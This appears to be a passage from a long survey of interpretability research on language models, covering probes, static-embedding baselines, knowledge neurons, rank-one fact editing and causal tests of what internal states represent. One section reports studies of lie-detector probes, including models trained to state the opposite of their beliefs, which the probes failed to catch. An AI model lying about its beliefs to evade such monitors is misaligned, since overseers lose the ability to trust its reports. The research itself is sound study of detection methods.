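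Conditional probing with static embeddings as the baseline tests whether a model provides any information beyond a fixed summary of the contexts in which each word appears. A positive result wouldn't show whether that extra information is meaning or more statistics. For example, a model can identify "love" as a noun from a preceding "the", but this pattern is itself a distributional regularity.

A probe may also rely on something that merely correlates with the property. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, tested this with grammatical gender in Spanish. They changed the gender of one noun in ordinary sentences, along with the words that agree with it, so that "el programador talentoso" became "la programadora talentosa". They left the rest of each sentence unchanged, even when the result was odd, as in "El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés"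 (the man gave birth to six babies). Probes had predicted gender from sentence-level vectors with over 90% accuracy. With the altered sentences included, accuracy fell to about 60%, close to chance. The original probes had probably relied on other words in the sentence that usually occur with one gender.

### Feed-forward neurons in untrained models

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) applied a sparse probing benchmark to feed-forward neurons. The benchmark tests whether a few of a layer's features, here neuron activations, are enough to predict a property of a text, such as its sentiment. Ye and colleagues also ran it on randomly initialised versions of the models.

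| Sparse probing accuracy, middle layer | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Randomly initialised model | 0.798 | 0.837 |

Training improved the scores of Gemma's neurons by 0.029 and Llama's by 0.039, far less than the margins of error of 0.158 and 0.098. This is probably because different words activate different neurons even when the weights are random, and a neuron that happens to respond to "excellent" may be enough to identify a favourable review. The layers may still have learned something in training, but this test is too easy to show it.

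A different test on the same benchmark separated trained from untrained layers a little better. In this test, a language model described what activates a neuron, then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on new text. Trained neurons scored 0.710 in Gemma and 0.751 in Llama, while untrained ones scored 0.679 and 0.656.

The study's main aim was to compare neurons with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning. The two were about equally interpretable on most measures. The autoencoders' features were easier to describe, with scores of 0.782 and 0.817, but their lead shrank to about 0.01 when the researchers counted only the ten most active neurons at a time. Autoencoders were also better at separating properties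 that tend to go together, such as gender and profession, although Ye and colleagues call that score unstable. Neurons were better at representing a simple concept without splitting it across several features. The autoencoders reproduced only 70% of the variation in the layer's output in Gemma and 59% in Llama.

One of the researchers also judged 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from Gemma by the ten texts that activated each most strongly, without knowing which were neurons and which were features. Eight neurons and nine features responded to a topic or other higher-level concept, while 36 neurons and 35 features had no clear pattern. The students in Geva and colleagues' study had found a pattern for every key vector, but they counted a pattern if at least three of 25 texts were similar, so estimates of how many neurons are interpretable depend heavily on the threshold.

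### Llama-2's map and timeline

The best-known argument from probes that language models have a world model is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or representations that reflect the real world, and concluded that their results supported the second.

In "Language Models Represent Space and Time", Gurnee and Tegmark ran tens of thousands of names through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict the latitude and longitude of places, the year historical figures died, and the dates of artworks and news headlines. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for historical figures, but only 0.36 for locations within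 New York City, many of them obscure. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and accuracy rose through roughly the first half of the layers before levelling off. Nonlinear probes were hardly more accurate than linear ones.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised an important objection to their own work. Suppose a model has a separate feature for each country, active for places in that country, and represents no other geography. A probe could learn from its training labels to add France's latitude whenever the France feature is active and Kenya's whenever the Kenya feature is active. The probe would produce a good map, but the coordinates would be stored in the probe rather than in the model.

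To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time from the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would score 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned geographic features, and note that a hierarchy of membership features that crosses national borders could produce the same result. They conjecture that these features belong to a larger model of the world that Llama-2 uses for inference, but say they have not shown this.

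### The same map from word vectors

Barenholtz repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places and historical figures, using static embeddings instead of Llama-2's internal states. The study kept the same names, split between training and test items, and type of probe. It represented a name with several words by the average of their vectors, which ignores word order. No language model processed the names.

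Three kinds of word embedding gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2-7B reached 0.88 for both latitude and longitude and 0.78 for year of death. But averaged word vectors are at a disadvantage because they mix the associations of every place called Washington with those of the president.

Barenholtz therefore also tried entity vectors, one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. Training adjusts each vector to predict the words around links to its article and the other articles it is linked with. The next table covers only places and people that have such a vector. The within-country column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average. Pairs of numbers are for latitude and longitude.

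| Representation | R² for places | Within-country correlation | Median error | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The entity vectors matched Pythia on places and Llama-2 on year of death. They don't process a name in context, so a high R² on these datasets can come from fixed associations alone. The comparison favours the vectors in some ways, because each one already belongs to a known entity and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz describes them as proof that fixed associations can be enough, not as a fair competitor to a transformer.

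Pythia's median error across places was less than half that of the entity vectors, although their R² values were almost the same. R² is calculated from squared errors, so a few very bad guesses can offset many good ones.

Barenholtz argues that most of the transformers' lead comes from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Predicting the average position of a place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. On the full set, replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for places in the true country raised its R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Places in the same country share a language, institutions and neighbouring towns, so word associations should work well for sorting places by country. A real map should also get positions within a country right, and the probes predicted those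 poorly.

However, training a probe on the whole world does little to improve its accuracy within countries, because errors there add so little to the total. Barenholtz also removed from Llama-2's states everything that a linear formula could predict from country membership, and trained a new probe on what was left. Its R² for world position was close to zero, but its within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 after the study also removed what static vectors could predict. Llama-2 therefore holds more local geography than the standard probe reveals, and most of it is not linearly predictable from the static vectors.

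The static vectors and the transformer nevertheless share most of the information the standard probe uses. When Barenholtz removed the part of Llama-2's states that static vectors could predict, R² for places fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions made almost no difference. Adding static vectors to the transformer's states raised R² by at most 0.01. Conditional probing would therefore give Llama-2 nearly the same lead over GloVe as simply subtracting their R² scores does, about 0.41 for latitude and 0.35 for longitude.

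The hardest test left one continent at a time out of the probe's training data, and every representation failed it, with negative R² for GloVe, Word2Vec, the entity vectors, Pythia and Llama-2. When the Americas were left out, the median error for places there was 152 degrees of longitude with Llama-2 and 142 with GloVe. When long periods of history were left out, R² was again negative for the static vectors but reached 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2.

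This is a hard test of a map, because most American longitudes lie outside the range the probe was trained on. A model could also store positions along a curve, as the theory of co-occurrence geometry predicts for calendar years. A linear formula fitted to one part of an accurate curve may be badly wrong on another. The failure therefore shows that none of these representations contains coordinates that a linear probe can extend to a new continent, but not that the models have no map.

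Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy alone cannot distinguish a world model from distributional associations, not that language models lack world models. Either could explain the transformers' lead. The largest transformer tested was Llama-2-7B, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's strongest results came from a model ten times that size, and today's leading models are much more capable than either. Barenholtz suggests testing texts that give a different location from the one their names imply. In a story about a town called New Moscow in Peru, for example, an average of static word embeddings would still be pulled towards Russia.

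### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same approach to two claims about internal states. One comes from *The Pain Axis*, in which Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) reported a direction for pain in 25 language models. Their main test has 200 short texts, half of which describe physical, social or other kinds of pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". The other half are controls, some of them frightening or unpleasant but not painful, such as "The footsteps behind me get closer. I feel:". To find the direction, they subtracted the average state for the controls from the average state for the pain texts, after removing the main ways the controls differ from one another.

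The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pain text scores higher on this direction than a randomly chosen control, with 0.5 expected from guessing. On texts not used to compute the direction, averaged static word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. A baseline that used only surface features such as keywords had reached 0.73, and an independent review had concluded from this that the separation was not lexical. The static vectors closed about half of the gap between 0.73 and 1.00, even though averaging ignores word order.

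Static vectors also partly reproduced the evidence that the direction was specific to pain. In the language models, the pain and fear directions originally seemed nearly unrelated, with a cosine of only 0.12, but the controls included fearful texts, and subtracting them had removed much of what pain and fear share. When the original researchers compared both with neutral texts instead, the cosine rose to 0.58. The corresponding cosines for GloVe were 0.05 and 0.61.

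The language models distinguished pain from intense positive experiences better than the static word vectors did. The static direction had an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71 on this distinction, while every language model separated the two, according to the original study. The pain direction also overlapped more with sadness in the language models than in the static vectors. So averaged word vectors account for much of the original result, but not all of it.

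The other claim comes from Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories in which a character feels a given emotion, and never to use the word for that emotion or its direct synonyms. They found directions in the model's activations that predicted the emotion, and interpreted them as broad concepts of particular emotions. But the stories could still use other vocabulary associated with the emotion. Their example for "desperate" is about a man who faces arrest, has no job and whose wife has left him.

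The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories on 12 emotions that another language model had written from the same instructions for an independent replication. Averaged static vectors distinguished each emotion from the others with a mean AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on topics that had not been used to compute the directions. They identified the correct emotion out of all 12 for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. Even the emotion word's own vector, computed without any stories, reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

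To check that the result did not depend on stories written to order, Barenholtz also used Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.82, and it fell by only about 0.01 when every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym was removed. Banning the emotion's name therefore does not rule out a lexical explanation. The results do not measure how well Claude's own activations would do on these stories. Averaged vectors also cannot be used for the original study's tests in which one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same. Both original studies also steered models with their directions, and a comparison of embeddings cannot test the steering results.

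### What the residual stream leaves unclear

Most of these probes read the residual stream, which attention layers also contribute to, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that feed-forward layers were responsible. Barenholtz found that averaging Llama-2's input embeddings over a name gave an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. The rest of the probe's accuracy came from processing in the layers, but the probe doesn't show which type of layer was responsible. Earlier research had pointed to feed-forward layers in the recall of other facts. Gurnee and Tegmark expected the same components to be involved here, but they did not test this.

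Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual feed-forward neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. Some of these neurons tracked place or time fairly well by themselves. One in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they held its activation at different values, the model's prediction of a work's decade changed in all three of their examples. They also set a "space neuron" to zero and listed the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most. Most of the words the model had to predict in these passages were codes for types of climate. For another such neuron, the word was often "Europe", as in a sentence calling Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

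These neurons are better evidence about feed-forward layers than the residual-stream probes, but they are as ambiguous as the map. A neuron that supplies climate codes and one that encodes which words go with tropical places could look the same in such a list. Researchers could at least isolate a layer's contribution with conditional probing, using the residual stream just before a feed-forward layer as the baseline and measuring what the layer's output adds. They would have to compare the result with that of an untrained layer, since any nonlinear layer can make some new information available to a linear probe.

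### True and false statements

A probe for truth would bear on reference more directly than a probe for latitude, because whether a sentence is true depends on what its words refer to. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined two such methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Azaria and Mitchell train a classifier on a model's internal states for statements labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues use no labels and instead look for a direction that meets consistency conditions, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one.

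Levinstein and Herrmann found that both probes failed to generalise in very basic ways. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes the main result as a failure on negated statements, even when the probes' training had included them. Negation is a useful test because "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" have nearly the same words but opposite truth values. A probe that detected only how well "Paris", "capital" and "France" go together would classify both as true.

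They also argued that such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs. A probe might instead find a property that correlates with truth in the training data, such as whether people commonly believe the statement. The consistency conditions don't rule this out, because people who believe a statement usually reject its negation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by the same two philosophers, proposes conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like.

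*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions how general the failure is. It suggests that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tests this in Llama models of increasing capability. However, it counts any AUC above 0.5 as success, which is a very lenient standard for a truth detector. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) found that Azaria and Mitchell's method also performed poorly on factual statements that a language model had generated from trivia questions, even when both training and testing used such statements.

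The problem persists in more recent models. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes on internal activations. In one test, prompts gave 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters a reason to lie, and all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. But both probes did much worse on 13 models that had been trained to state the opposite of what they believed. The models' written reasoning confirmed what they believed. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

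### What follows from a successful probe

- Success on new examples establishes that a function of the chosen type can predict the property from the model's states, for examples like those tested.
- If the probe also does clearly better than on random labels, on an untrained copy of the model and on static embeddings of the same items, it is likely that the model's processing has made the property, or something closely tied to it, easier to use.
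- It remains open whether the model uses that information, which layers produced it, and whether the state stands for the property or for words that tend to accompany it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, counts carrying information as only one of four conditions that together are enough for a state to be a representation.

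## Changing neurons and weights

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers can intervene by changing an activation or a weight and checking whether the output changes as expected under their interpretation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. A probe might predict from the model's activations whether a square holds a black disc. But perhaps the activations contain only the list of moves so far, and the probe learned from its own training data how to turn moves into a board. Researchers can test this by editing the activations so that they indicate a white disc. If the model relies on that information to predict the next move, its predictions should change to fit the new board.

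A successful intervention can show that a model uses a state without showing what that state stands for. With feed-forward layers, success usually means only that a particular word becomes more likely.

### Ten vectors and toxic text

In a simple toxicity experiment, Geva and colleagues searched the word lists of GPT-2's value vectors for coherent sets of positive words, such as "safe" and "thank", and chose ten vectors in less than five minutes. They fixed the activations of the ten corresponding neurons at 3, a high value, for every input. The model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out extremely toxic text, and an automatic classifier rated the continuations.

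Changing vectors picked by hand from lists of their top words reduced the share of toxic continuations from 58.5% to 30.8%. Ten vectors picked by automatic grading of their top words reduced it only to 52.7%, so the hand-read lists were a useful guide to what the vectors do. The hand-picked change also raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 21.7 to 25.3.

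This confirms that the word lists have a causal effect on the output, but the vectors need not represent safety or politeness to produce it. Promoting ten lists of pleasant words should make the text more pleasant either way. The effect did go beyond vocabulary in one respect, since blocking a list of banned words reduced toxicity only to 46.9%. But word statistics could explain this too, because each polite word the model writes becomes part of the context for the next one, and in ordinary text insults seldom follow polite words.

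### Knowledge neurons

Other researchers looked for neurons that hold particular facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, which fills in blanks in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They gave every feed-forward neuron a score for its contribution to the right answer. Let P(x) be the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron's activation is x, and let a be its actual activation. The score adds up the effect of raising the activation gradually from zero:

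score = a · ∫₀¹ P′(s·a) ds = P(a) − P(0)

The integral reduces to a simple difference. The score is the amount of probability that "Dublin" would lose if the neuron were switched off.

For each fact, Dai and colleagues worded the same question in about nine ways on average. For each wording, they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top-scoring neuron. They then kept only the neurons that most of the wordings shared, which was meant to remove neurons that respond to the phrasing. About four neurons per fact remained, mostly in the top layers. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and two facts of different kinds shared almost none.

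Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The drop was partly expected, because the researchers chose the neurons using a score that measures how much that probability falls when a neuron is switched off. Doubling the activations is a more independent test.

The neurons for Ireland's capital were highly active on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", with "Dublin" blanked out, and much less active on a sentence that called Dublin the most iconic destination in Ireland. They therefore respond to more than the word "Ireland", but a neuron that responded to "capital" near "Ireland" would behave the same way.

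To change a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the embedding of the old answer from the value vectors and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. In effect, the edit writes a word into the value vector. When it works, it shows that these neurons can determine which word fills the blank, but the procedure does not change what the model could infer about Ireland. Dai and colleagues left open whether a transformer can use its stored knowledge for reasoning. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) has since extended the search to models that also process images.

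### Rank-one editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the whole layer as the memory instead of single neurons. They began by asking where a model recalls a fact, using a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its internal states.
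2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the model usually fails.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean state, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve properties of the subject at the end of its name, and that attention then carries this information to the end of the sentence, where the model uses it to predict the answer.

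Their editing method, ROME, tests this by rewriting one layer. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first records the layer's activations at the end of "Space Needle" and averages them over about 50 texts, giving a list of numbers m*. It then searches for an output o* that would make the model predict "Paris" if the layer produced it at that point. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the edited model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

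The third step changes the value vectors so that m* produces o* instead of the old output o. Each value vector vᵢ becomes

vᵢ + uᵢ · (o* − o) / (u · m*)

where u is m* adjusted to give less weight to activations that are common in ordinary text. Every value vector moves along the same direction, o* − o, by a different amount, which is what "rank-one" means. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify which layer of a model someone has edited.

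The formula also determines how far an edit spreads. For another input with activations m, the layer's output changes by

(u · m) / (u · m*) · (o* − o)

Suppose a layer has three neurons, m* = (2, 1, 0), and we leave out the adjustment so that u = m*. The edit doesn't affect an input with activations (0, 0, 3), while an input with activations (1, 0, 2) gets 2/5 of the change. So the edit affects a text only to the extent that the text activates the same neurons as the subject's name.

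Meng and colleagues tested the method on thousands of false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The first two columns below show how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The third shows how often it kept the right answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| GPT-2 XL | Edited sentence | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
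| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary retraining of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Rank-one editing | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After the edit about Curie, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine and that he worked with a fellow physician. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. The edit thus affected sentences that don't contain "medicine", although "vaccine" and "physician" often occur near that word. Meng and colleagues also reported that edits work in only one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits.

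### Where facts are and where edits work

If a layer stores a fact, edits to that fact should work best in that layer. Meng and colleagues had found that, averaged over many facts, edits worked best in the layers where causal tracing located the facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made this comparison separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside the usual editing range of layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 16 to 20.

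Hase and colleagues found almost no relation between the strength of a fact's trace in a layer and the success of an edit there. In layer 6, the editing method's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason is that edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer to explain. But the lack of relation also held for other measures of success, other editing methods, another model and another set of facts.

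They also tried tasks closer to causal tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Tracing helped most with the last task, but never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Causal tracing may correctly identify where a model carries a piece of information, but a successful edit there doesn't confirm the location, because the edit would probably have worked in other layers too. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tries to change models' moral judgements, skipped causal tracing and applied rank-one editing to a default layer.

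### Grammatical number in two neurons

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue more generally against the idea that feed-forward layers store knowledge. They first applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar. BERT had to fill in "those" or "that" in sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses".

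The method found one neuron for plural words and another for singular ones. It found the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and never for "this" or "that". When Niu and colleagues switched this neuron off, plural words not used in the search, such as "both", "several" and "various", also became less likely, while most singular words became more likely.

A method designed to find neurons for facts finds neurons for grammar equally well. Both kinds were in the same upper layers and stood out from other neurons to a similar degree. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that one mechanism handles both, so that choosing "Seattle" over "Rome" is the same kind of operation as choosing "is" over "are".

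They deny that the neurons contain knowledge of grammar for two reasons. First, switching off the neurons had a weak effect. It changed probabilities but overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right and the wrong word. Second, the plural neuron also affected "scattered", which usually appears with a plural noun but doesn't require one ("scattered rioting" is correct). This fits a record of which words occur together better than a rule of grammar, which wouldn't apply to "scattered".

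The second argument is less decisive than it looks. Scattered things normally number more than one, so we would also expect a neuron that represented the idea of "more than one" to favour "scattered". The result is evidence against the neuron following a strict grammatical rule, but it doesn't show whether the neuron represents plural meaning or only tracks which words tend to occur with plurals.

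### Edits that fail to carry over

Niu and colleagues then tested whether rank-one editing meets two requirements for a change in knowledge. A model edited to output that Canada's capital is Rome should also output that Rome is the capital of Canada. If the edit makes it output that a lawyer treats toothache, it should also output that a lawyer treats tooth pain.

The edits did poorly on reversed statements and synonyms. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made it recommend a lawyer for "my toothache", but it still recommended a dentist for "my tooth pain" and "my odontalgia". In larger tests, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B completed the edited sentences as intended in at least 96% of cases but scored much lower on reversal and synonyms. Edits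 to grammar were just as narrow. Changing "are" to "is" after "the authors" did not change the verb after "the pilots".

Niu and colleagues conclude from this that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. These complex patterns govern which tokens the model produces. People can often describe them in linguistic terms, but they don't correspond to facts or rules. The researchers argue that explaining knowledge requires looking at whole circuits that include attention.

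Some of the failures come from the tests or from the editing method. In the reversal test, an edit counted as successful only if the model then preferred "Canada" to "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". A person who believed that Canada's capital was Rome might still answer "Italy", since nothing suggested that Rome was no longer Italy's capital. In the larger synonym test, Niu and colleagues changed a philosopher's field from philosophy to linguistics, then prompted the model with the person's name followed by "is a" to see whether it would say "linguist". But rank-one editing tries to preserve how the model continues prompts of this form.

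The method also generally limits how far edits spread, because an edit's effect depends on how closely a text's activations resemble those at the end of the original subject's name. Earlier tests with paraphrases kept that name word for word, so the same activations recurred and the edits carried over. "Ottawa" activates the layer differently from "Canada", so an edit made at "Canada" leaves what the model recalls at "Ottawa" unchanged.

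The toothache example is harder to dismiss. If "toothache" and "tooth pain" had produced nearly the same activations in the layer, the edit would have affected both. It did not, which suggests that the two phrases do not share a single stored item at this layer.

These experiments therefore show that such an edit changes an association with a particular name but doesn't give the model a new belief with its usual consequences. They are weaker evidence about what the layer stored before the edit. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a similar weakness in ordinary models, the "reversal curse", in which a model can handle "A is B" but fail on "B is A". These models may generally store each direction of a fact separately. Whether that counts as knowledge depends on how much consistency one requires.

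Editing a fact in a model sometimes also changes its answers about what that fact implies. Niu and colleagues cite a test by Yao and colleagues in which an edit changed Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then name Boston instead of Dublin as the city where he studied. Edits passed tests of this kind about half the time, compared with about 90% for tests that paraphrased the edited fact.

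### Changes with consistent consequences

The board game Othello provides a clearer case. Li and colleagues, whose experiment Goldstein and Levinstein describe, trained a transformer on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. The trained model nearly always predicted legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. Probes identified the contents of each of the 64 squares with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change the contents of a square, the model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board.

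This result is informative because the edit and its effects concern different squares. Suppose a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square. Black may play on the empty square because this traps the white disc between two black ones. If the white disc turns black, this row no longer makes the move legal. Editing the middle square should therefore lower the score of the token for the empty square. A state that only promoted or suppressed the edited square's own token wouldn't have this effect.

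Goldstein and Levinstein caution that the rules of Othello are a kind of grammar that allows some sequences of moves and forbids others, so a model of the board may not amount to a model of physical causes. The edit changed activations in the residual stream, so it doesn't show that feed-forward layers encode the board state.

For large language models, the best-known demonstration is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that Templeton and colleagues found with a sparse autoencoder. The feature is active when a text mentions the bridge in any of several languages, when a text describes it without naming it, and when the model receives a picture of it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* recounts that researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model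 replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and suspension cables, instead of answering that it was an AI without a body. It also steered conversations on other topics back to the bridge.

The paper treats this as evidence that the feature affects the model's behaviour and doesn't merely correlate with the bridge. The model fitted the bridge into an answer about itself, which is more than listing words associated with it. But the orange colour and suspension cables in the reply are also what one would expect from raising the scores of those words. A setting of ten times the maximum is also far outside normal use, and may produce behaviour in which the feature ordinarily plays no part.

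Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the emotion directions they had found in it. How to interpret the results depends on the outcome measured. If steering with a desperation direction made a story mention more arrests and debts, the result would be as ambiguous as the original decoding. Vocabulary alone would explain much less of a change in which of two neutrally worded options the model chose.

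### Saying "coffee" and representing coffee

The same ambiguity affects the drinks vector. If raising its activation makes GPT-2 output "coffee", the vector may represent coffee, or it may only raise the word's probability. Measuring this effect can't show which is true, because the arithmetic of vocabulary projection guarantees it in either case.

Rank-one editing offers one argument against the simpler interpretation. The edit takes effect at the end of "Space Needle", where the next word is something like "is", and "Paris" comes several tokens later. The layer must therefore supply something that attention can use later, rather than simply push towards the next word. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, feed-forward layers generally recall facts this way, adding information about a subject at the subject's own position, where later tokens can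 use it as needed. The layer could still be supplying little more than an instruction to say "Paris" when a place name is due.

A better test would measure conclusions whose wording doesn't overlap with the vector's list. One could raise the drinks vector while a model reads "Maria put the cup in her bag", and then ask whether the bag might get wet. The answer is "yes" or "no", and neither is a drink. For two answers A and B, the vector's direct effect on the logarithm of p(A)/p(B) is

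m · (e_A − e_B) · v

if one ignores the final rescaling. Here m is the amount added to the activation, v is the value vector, and e_A and e_B are the output rows of the two answers. If this quantity is close to zero and the model nevertheless moves from "no" to "yes", the later layers must have done something with the vector. Asking the opposite question, whether the bag will stay dry, would rule out a general push towards "yes". A vector of the same size for some other group of words would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

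Even then, "wet" and "bag" have their own associations with "tea" and "spill", so the later layers might be following word statistics through an additional step. The most convincing cases are those where the answer depends on a rule, as with Nadaf's function vector for antonyms. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiment with GPT-J, inserting the state for a number from another sum raised the score of the other sum's answer, which is a different token from the number itself. Both are evidence of something like a conceptual role, but neither concerns a single value vector. A test in which the model receives and produces only text also can't establish reference, such as a link to actual coffee.

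### When a causal test is too easy

A large probe can succeed by memorising its labels, and causal tests have a similar weakness. Suppose someone claims that a model works out whether a drink is hot before it answers a question. Testing this requires a mapping that specifies which internal states count as "hot" and which as "cold". The tester can then replace a "hot" state with a "cold" one and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

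If the mapping can be any function, it can be a table that lists, for each question, a state that leads the model to give the answer expected for a cold drink, labeled as the "cold" version of the original state. The test is then guaranteed to succeed, even if the model never computes temperature. An untrained network could also pass, as long as each required answer has some state that leads to it. Success is informative only if the mapping is limited, for example to changes along a single direction, and also works on questions that the researchers didn't use to build it.

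Rank-one editing has some of this flexibility. The output o* contains 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL, and the method searches for values that produce the desired answer. That helps explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in almost any layer, including layers where tracing had found little. Success on the edited sentence is therefore weak evidence about what the layer stored. Results for paraphrases, similar subjects and reversals are more informative, because the search does not optimise for them directly.

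The Othello experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers fitted their probes to the contents of the board, not to the moves the model would predict after an edit, so the edit could have failed to change the predicted moves as expected. The drinks vector needs no fitting because training has already fixed its direction. But a test that only counts drinks in the output checks an effect that follows from the word list.

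## Whether text alone can supply meaning

Interventions on a text-only model do not settle whether its vectors refer to anything. Some researchers think no experiment is needed to show that they don't, because a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the words are about. Others think text can supply meaning but disagree about how. GPT-2 is a useful test case because it learned only from text.

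### The octopus and the dictionary

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form has no way, even in principle, to learn meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

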